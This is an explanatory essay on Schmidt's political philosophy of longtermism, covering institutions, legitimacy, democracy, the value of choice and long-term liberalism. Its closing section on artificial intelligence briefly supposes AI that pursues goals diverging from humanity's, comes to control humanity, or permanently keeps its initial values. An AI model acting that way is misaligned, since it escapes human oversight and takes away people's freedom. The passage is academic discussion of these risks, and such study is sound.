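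A consequentialist might reply that my choice has a tiny chance of making a very large difference. This reply leads to a problem known as fanaticism. Suppose you can either save a hundred lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. A quadrillion divided by a trillion is a thousand, so the gamble saves a thousand lives in expectation, ten times as many as the safe option. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved must take the gamble, although it will almost certainly save nobody. A donor to a research group that works on extinction risks may be in a similar position.

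Schmidt and Barrett think institutions can often avoid the problem because they have a much better chance of making a difference. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a state could cut the risk of a pandemic that kills everyone from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. Its chance of preventing such a pandemic would be one in a thousand, a billion times better than the chance of success in the gamble, and few people would call it fanatical to try.

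But somebody has to persuade the state, and a single campaigner may have only a tiny chance of doing so. Barrett and Schmidt raised this objection themselves in 2022. In the final version, they say they are comparing two moral views, not telling individuals to work on institutions. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it makes the argument more useful to a finance minister than to a voter.

*Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews *Essays on Longtermism* chapter by chapter, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer writes that longtermists are in no position to reorganise society, so it is more useful to ask where individuals should work and donate. Because the reviewer wants to maximise future welfare, they also see little use in discussing justice as a goal in itself. Here the reviewer overlooks that Schmidt and Barrett's main argument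 for institutional longtermism rests on doing good and does not assume any theory of justice.

The other two objections are that a duty to do as much good as possible would take over people's lives, and that it would leave no room for favouring friends and family. Both seem weaker when applied to governments, which have no private lives to take over and whose legislators we expect not to favour their friends. But governments pass their burdens on to people through taxes, and many citizens expect their government to put them ahead of foreigners, especially foreigners in the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett leave both points open.

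### High stakes, legitimacy and democracy

Most political philosophers think that institutions should do more than produce good outcomes. They should also be just and respect people's rights, for example. Longtermists often answer with what Schmidt and Barrett, adapting Greaves and MacAskill, call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, the consequences largely outweigh everything else.
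2. When we choose between institutions that significantly affect the long-term future, the stakes are very high.
3. So in these choices, the consequences largely determine which institution we should choose.

The first premise draws on the common view that in an emergency, such as a war or the aftermath of an earthquake, a government may override rights that it must normally respect. The second premise fails on some views in population ethics and on views that small harms to many people cannot be added together. Schmidt and Barrett set these views aside to test the argument against political values.

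Legitimacy, a government's right to rule, is the hardest case for longtermists. Common theories base it on citizens' consent, on fair democratic procedures, or on whether the government can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. A government that imposed longtermist policies on unwilling voters would fail all these tests. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies, including climate change, can make it legitimate for governments to use powers they would not normally have. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that a state can earn the right to rule simply by doing enough good, and warn that a government that declares a permanent emergency is itself a long-term danger.

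Their warning also weakens the first premise. We accept emergency powers in wars and earthquakes partly because such emergencies end. The long-term future is always at stake, so a government that could set consent aside to protect that future would never have to give up those powers.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024) treat justification to all reasonable citizens in a similar way in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. They start from the fact that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. Suppose an official has 60 percent confidence in consequentialism and 40 percent in a theory that strictly forbids killing, and that killing someone would have slightly better consequences than sparing him. If the killing scores +1 on the first theory and −100 on the second, its expected score is 0.6 − 40 = −39.4, so the official should not kill even though he finds consequentialism more likely.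 The same kind of weighing gives governments reason to take seriously the moral views of citizens who reject a law. But it can't support an absolute ban on such laws, because a large enough benefit could outweigh those citizens' objections. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that justifying laws to all reasonable people is a weighty principle that high stakes can override.

Longtermists can also appeal to legitimacy. Extinction would kill people alive today, so a government may be able to justify protection against it to everyone. More radically, if a state must justify itself to everyone it rules, and it rules future people too, then ignoring them makes it less legitimate. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that today's governments do not rule future people, because future people can repeal our laws. His reply holds for a tax law, but not for a decision that leads to extinction, which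 nobody could reverse.

Democracy raises the same conflict, since voters may reject longtermist policies. The philosopher John Halstead argues that nearly every theory of democracy allows better outcomes to outweigh fair procedures when enough is at stake. If he is right, we need to ask which system is best for the future. Elections encourage politicians to think only a few years ahead, but authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, by the writer Roman Krznaric, who found that democracies do better. This is a single index and shows only a correlation, but Schmidt and Barrett are right that advocates of authoritarian rule have little evidence to counter it.

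Schmidt and Barrett are less convincing on the wisdom of crowds. They suggest that if experts are hardly better than anyone else at judging the distant future, the case for relying on diverse crowds is stronger. Defenders of democracy often appeal to Condorcet's theorem, which says that a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time. The theorem therefore helps only if ordinary people have some ability to judge questions about the distant future. Three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 65 percent of the time, but if each is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35 percent of the time.

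### How far the effects reach

Schmidt and Barrett distinguish full longtermism, which covers the next millions or billions of years, from medium longtermism, which covers the next few thousand. They think medium longtermism is easier to defend because full longtermism faces a problem with extinction risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every century, which is within the range of estimates that Schmidt and Juijn cite for the present century. Then humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries if it survives this one, and removing this century's risk adds only one century in expectation. If the risk instead falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one, removing this century's 10 percent risk adds about 1,000 centuries. Full longtermists therefore seem to need the controversial assumption that we live in an unusually dangerous time and that the danger will soon pass.

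Medium longtermism does not need this assumption, because institutions could improve people's lives for as long as humanity lasts. But it also lowers the stakes. If about ten billion people are born in each of ten centuries, the future holds 100 billion people, a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate. That is still many more people than are alive today, and enough to show that institutions should take the future seriously, but it is a much weaker reason for setting legitimacy or democracy aside. Schmidt and Barrett admit that they often conflate the different versions of longtermism, which matters most when the interests of future people are weighed against legitimacy or democracy.

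Even medium longtermism requires institutions to have lasting effects. For evidence of effects over the longest periods, Schmidt and Barrett point to persistence studies, in which researchers use events from hundreds or thousands of years ago to explain differences between societies today. They cite critical reviews of this work in a footnote but do not answer the criticism. A reformer would also need to know in advance which institutions will last and whether their effects will be good. The American constitution has endured, as its founders intended, but Hungary's ombudsperson for future generations, a post created for the purpose Schmidt has in mind, did not last.

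Longtermism also depends heavily on rich donors. Schmidt and Barrett mention the worry that this is undemocratic, which became more pressing when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had a longtermist charity, collapsed amid allegations of fraud. They suggest it may apply more to individual philanthropists than to institutions. But philanthropists also pay for research on what institutions should do. Schmidt and Juijn give the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as an example of rich donors funding work on existential risk. It recommended grants of 2,395,000 pounds for the Global Priorities Institute's running costs. These grants are not evidence that donors influenced Schmidt's conclusions, and he and Juijn received no funding for their paper.

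The same dependence is a problem for their argument about elite capture. If rich donors pay for work that reduces existential risk, inequality might be good for the future. Schmidt and Juijn reply that reducing income inequality would still leave some people rich enough to be major donors. But those people could also still afford to lobby governments, so reducing inequality would do less to prevent elite capture than the argument requires.

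## The freedom of future people, and what he says about AI

In his work with Barrett and Juijn, Schmidt mostly asked how institutions affect future people's well-being. In *The Freedom of Future People*, he returned to his older subject, freedom, and asked what happens to liberal political philosophy if it counts the freedom of people who do not exist yet. The Global Priorities Institute released the working paper in September 2023, and *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the article in April 2025. The published abstract, which PhilPeople reproduces in part, opens with the same question and thesis.

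Several philosophers had argued that liberal freedom fits badly with duties to future people, because protecting the climate may require restrictions on cars and cheap meat, which liberals seem bound to oppose. They therefore preferred a republican theory or one based on an ideal of the good life. Schmidt thinks they overlooked that future people need options too. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it ruled against the government's climate legislation for leaving too much of the reduction in emissions for later. The court held that the constitution protects freedom over time.

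### Long-term liberalism

Schmidt calls his view long-term liberalism. He holds that freedom should be a central goal when we design institutions, make policy and set social norms, and that we should often be particularly concerned with their expected effects on how much freedom people have in the long-term future and who has it. He leaves open whether the long term means several hundred years or many millions.

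His argument starts from the reasons for valuing freedom now. Carter compares freedom to money, which people value because it can buy whatever they turn out to want, not just a particular bar of chocolate. Schmidt adds reasons that concern whole societies. In a free society, people can learn from one another's ways of living, and a government that leaves them choices does less damage if it is wrong about what makes a life good. These reasons don't depend on when a person is born, so liberals should value future people's freedom too.

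Some of these reasons may get stronger over time. If societies keep changing as quickly as they have for the past two hundred years, future people will want things we cannot predict, and it is safer to leave them options than to leave them what we would like ourselves. Schmidt also compares experiments in living to basic research, which is often expensive and worthwhile only if people have a long time to use the results. But this comparison supports freedom now for the sake of later people's well-being, not for the sake of their freedom.

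### Scale and level

A liberal could accept all this and still give most weight to the present. The Scale Argument applies the standard case for longtermism to freedom: with so many future people, any predictable effect on their freedom would usually be vast, so their freedom should sometimes weigh more heavily.

To compare outcomes, Schmidt adds up everyone's freedom but gives more weight to gains for people who have little, a rule called prioritarianism. He also allows for a duty to respect freedom, which he interprets as guaranteeing each person enough of it and avoiding severe, unjustified losses. The number of people affected matters for this duty too, because a bad policy could leave far more future people than present people without enough freedom.

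A change in humanity's course could affect future freedom in several ways. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so later societies may have to keep spending money on protection against floods and droughts, which would leave them with fewer options. A nuclear winter might leave too few survivors to rebuild. Schmidt also worries about lock-in, in which particular values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time. The economist Bryan Caplan fears that centralising power globally would make a permanent totalitarian government more likely. This is a difficulty for longtermists because they also want countries to cooperate against pandemics and nuclear war. Schmidt and Barrett leave open how much centralisation longtermists should support.

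Extinction would leave future people with no options at all.

According to the Level Argument, future people may also be much freer than we are. Industrialisation greatly increased what people can do, and Schmidt thinks that medicine, automation and more liberal norms about gender and family life could increase it further. If so, we have a reason to steer towards the freer futures and to survive long enough to reach them.

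### Can people have too much choice?

The Level Argument rests on the assumption that more freedom would still be good for people who already have a lot. Schmidt defends this assumption in "Do we have too much choice?" (2025). He argues against the Sufficiency View, his term in the PhilPeople abstract for the view that increasing choice is important only up to a level close to what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today.

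The best-known evidence for this view comes from psychology. Barry Schwartz, the psychologist who wrote *The Paradox of Choice*, described a shop with so many kinds of jeans that buying a pair took a day. Studies suggest that people with more options may put more effort into choosing one, regret turning down the others, blame themselves for poor results, expect too much of what they pick, or put off choosing.

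Schmidt replies that these effects are unreliable. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues combined 50 studies in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, with more options making people worse off in some studies and better off in others. A 2015 review found that overload depends on conditions such as how hard the options are to compare and whether people already know what they like. Most of the studies also measure reactions shortly after a single decision, so they can miss later benefits, as when someone spends an afternoon finding the right jeans and then buys the same ones for years.

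He also cites a 2008 study of 56 countries, led by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which found that free choice has a major effect on happiness. This is weaker support because the study measured how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives, which can differ from how many options they actually have.

Schmidt relies on other arguments for levels of choice that nobody has had yet, because no study can test them. A northern European in 1982 might have thought she had enough choice, although income per person was 40 to 45 percent lower than it is now and society was much less accepting of gay people. We may be making the same mistake about how much choice we have today. In a 2020 study, researchers asked participants, mostly Americans, at random moments whether they wanted to skip to the end of what they were doing. They wanted to skip about 40 percent of their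 day, and when they were working they wanted to skip it 69 percent of the time. If technology did more of this work, people would have more time to use as they liked.

This is a good case that even people in rich countries could benefit from more freedom. It supports the Level Argument less well, because that argument concerns people who may have many times our options. Schmidt accepts that extra choice might stop being valuable at some absurdly high level, and says the practical dispute is about increases from where we are now or will be soon. It remains uncertain how much people who are already far freer than us would gain.

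### Why longtermists should be liberals

Schmidt also argues in the other direction, that people who care about the distant future should want it to be free. His main reason is that we know so little about it, so longtermists should prefer actions that turn out well in many possible futures and on many moral views. A lasting theocracy might appeal to someone who was sure that one religion was true, but it would be a disaster on most other views. Freedom has at least some value on many views, and it stays useful if people's desires change.

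Longtermists should also prefer actions that later people can reverse. People in 2300 will probably know more than we do, and they will certainly know more about their own circumstances. We can also help them by investing in education, research and good public institutions. Free societies have an advantage here because people can try new ideas and criticise old ones.

But keeping decisions reversible can conflict with protecting freedom. Germany's constitution forbids amending some of its principles, including human dignity. This takes an option away from future voters to protect the options of future individuals. A long-term liberal can defend such a clause as protection against something worse, but it is still a lock-in, and people alive now have to decide which values are safe enough to make permanent.

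Moral uncertainty does not always favour leaving people free. Schmidt grants, for example, that allowing factory farming might carry moral risks that far outweigh its possible benefits.

### The Swamping Objection

Long-term liberalism turns the dispute over cars and cheap meat into a comparison between some people's freedom and other people's. Suppose, as an invented example, that the value of a person's freedom is the square root of the number of options she has, so that each extra option adds less than the one before. A climate policy would reduce the options of 10 people alive today from 100 to 90 each. Each would lose 10 − 9.49 = 0.51, for a total of about 5.1. If the policy works, it will raise the options of 1,000 future people from 81 to 100 each. Each would gain 10 − 9 = 1, for a total of 1,000. With a 1 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 10, so the policy is worth it.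 With a 0.5 percent chance, the expected gain is 5, slightly less than the loss.

These results seem reasonable, but they change if the policy would help 100 trillion future people, the lower of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. The policy would then be worthwhile with any chance of success above about one in 20 trillion. Taking away all the freedom of the 10 present people could even be justified on this calculation. That would be a loss of 100, while a one-in-100-billion chance of helping 100 trillion people has an expected value of 1,000. A theory that was supposed to protect freedom would then allow governments to sacrifice present people's freedom for tiny chances of a better future. Schmidt calls this worry the Swamping Objection.

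Giving priority to people with less freedom provides some protection. If the 1,000 future people would have 400 options anyway, raising them to 419 would add only about 0.47 each. At a 1 percent chance, the expected gain would be 4.7, and the policy would be the worse choice. Schmidt accepts that, for this reason, helping the global poor might come before making very free future people even freer. But if the future population were large enough, its total gain would still outweigh the gain to the poor.

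Schmidt thinks some restrictions on present freedom are justified, as with climate change, and he notes that longtermists can add limits on what may be done to present people. But he mainly argues that serious conflicts between present and future freedom will be uncommon. His General Convergence claim is that aiming for a good long-term distribution of freedom usually gives us strong reasons to protect freedom now. Because institutions tend to last, a free society today makes a free society later more likely, while unfreedom can reinforce itself through elite capture. Schmidt points out that promises of a short dictatorship followed by communist freedom have not turned out well.

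These premises are all empirical. They are plausible when applied to courts, elections and a free press, but they give less reason to protect particular people. If the 10 people in the example lose a tenth of their options and their country's institutions stay the same, their loss need not make anyone less free later. General Convergence then gives no reason to spare them that loss.

Schmidt makes a separate claim about catastrophes, where the stakes are highest. He calls it Risk Convergence, and it holds that most measures that reduce catastrophic risk also preserve or increase people's expected freedom in the near term. Part of his case is again empirical. Catastrophes reduce freedom as well as well-being, and they could happen soon. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. There are also affordable ways to reduce the risk. Carl Shulman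 and Elliott Thornley argue that reducing catastrophic risk passes the US government's ordinary cost-benefit tests even counting only the near-term benefits.

Schmidt's example of a catastrophe that reduced freedom is the COVID-19 pandemic, which did so partly through lockdowns. But governments imposed those lockdowns to limit the catastrophe. Vaccine research barely restricts people's freedom, whereas closing schools and borders restricts it a lot, so Risk Convergence depends heavily on which measures a government chooses.

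The rest of his case is more philosophical. Maria Paola Ferretti, a political philosopher, argues that imposing a risk on people makes them less free because it lowers the chance that they can use their options. If someone plans to play Russian roulette with you in your sleep, you are already less free, even if the gun never fires. Reducing catastrophic risk therefore makes people freer, other things being equal. The gain may be small, though. Suppose a woman has 100 options and a measure reduces her chance of dying in a catastrophe this year from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Her expected options rise from 99.8 to 99.9. If the measure also removes one ordinary option, it lowers her expected freedom this year overall.

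Schmidt's other philosophical argument comes from Samuel Scheffler, who imagines that people can no longer have children. Many activities, such as research and building good institutions, would then lose much of their point. Schmidt had similarly told Boomsma in 2022 that people implicitly assume others will carry on their projects after they die. If better options add more to freedom, as Schmidt holds, reducing the risk of extinction makes people freer now. He concedes that this argument fails if the risk is already so low that reducing it further would not improve anyone's options.

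Even if both convergence claims are true, they show only that conflicts are uncommon. When one arises, a long-term liberal has to either accept the result of the calculation or limit what governments may do to present people. Schmidt does not say what the limit should be.

### Extinction and population ethics

The climate policy in the example helps people who will exist anyway. Preventing extinction also means that more people will exist, and philosophers disagree about whether this is good in itself. Schmidt asks whether we have a duty to "make free people" as well as to "make people free".

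If we do, the case for preventing extinction is very strong. On the square-root measure, raising someone's freedom from 81 options to 100 adds 1, but a new person with 100 options adds 10. This follows from totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total of some good, in this case weighted freedom. Its drawback is that an enormous population with hardly any freedom could be better than a smaller and very free one.

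Other theories give extinction less weight. According to the Asymmetry, it is bad to create people whose lives will go badly but not good to create people whose lives will go well. Schmidt assumes something similar about the duty to respect freedom. That duty therefore gives only a weak reason to prevent extinction, mainly that people might live through a period of severe unfreedom before humanity died out. If what matters is average freedom, extra people make things better only if they are freer than average, and the argument for preventing extinction relies on the Level Argument.

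Schmidt discusses a compromise for someone who is unsure which theory is right. On this proposal, a new person makes the world better if her freedom is above a certain range, worse if it is below the range, and neither if it is within it. If the range ran from 30 to 60 options, adding a person with 100 would make the world better and adding a person with 20 would make it worse. A long totalitarian future could then be worse than extinction, so the value of survival would depend on how free people were likely to be.

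Making future people freer, given that humanity survives, is much less controversial. Schmidt argues that this matters on a wide range of theories, including those based on total or average freedom. Long-term liberals therefore need to settle whether creating people is good only when a government must choose between preventing extinction and improving the lives of those who will exist anyway.

### Artificial intelligence

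Schmidt has said little about AI, and most of it concerns how AI could affect the long-term future. An exception is his 2020 survey with Engelen, in which they worried about machine learning in digital nudges. In March 2022, he described two problems to Boomsma. The alignment problem is that AI might surpass human intelligence and pursue goals that no longer match ours. The control problem is that a superintelligent AI might come to control humanity. He called these "the more surprising issues" for people who care about the long term, and said working on them could make a very big difference.

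In the 2023 working paper, Schmidt added the entrenchment problem, the risk that an authoritarian country might use AI to secure its power and values. A dictator with a superintelligent system might extend his rule far beyond his country's borders and even beyond his own lifetime. Schmidt thinks building and defending liberal institutions now would reduce this risk. He also wrote that AI could greatly increase freedom, for example by freeing people from work they would rather not do. In "Do we have too much choice?" he again suggested that AI might raise productivity, and said people might be able to work less if the gains were well distributed.

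Schmidt and Barrett mention that AI-driven surveillance could help dictators stay in power, and that a very powerful AI might permanently keep its initial values. They call AI governance an important area for longtermists and think political philosophers could contribute to it, but they give it only two sentences in a list of topics for further research.

AI remains a side topic in Schmidt's work. None of his articles that the University of Groningen lists for 2025 and 2026 is mainly about AI. His statements about AI risk mostly summarise concerns that other longtermists had already raised, and he does not estimate how likely the different outcomes are.

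He has also not applied his debate with the republicans to the control problem. If an AI had unchecked power over humanity but left people all the options they have now, they would be unfree on the republican view, like the slave with the kindly master, but as free as before on the liberal view, unless the AI was likely to start interfering. Schmidt counts AI takeover as a loss of freedom, but if his account considers only people's options, whether a takeover makes them less free depends on what the AI would do with its power.
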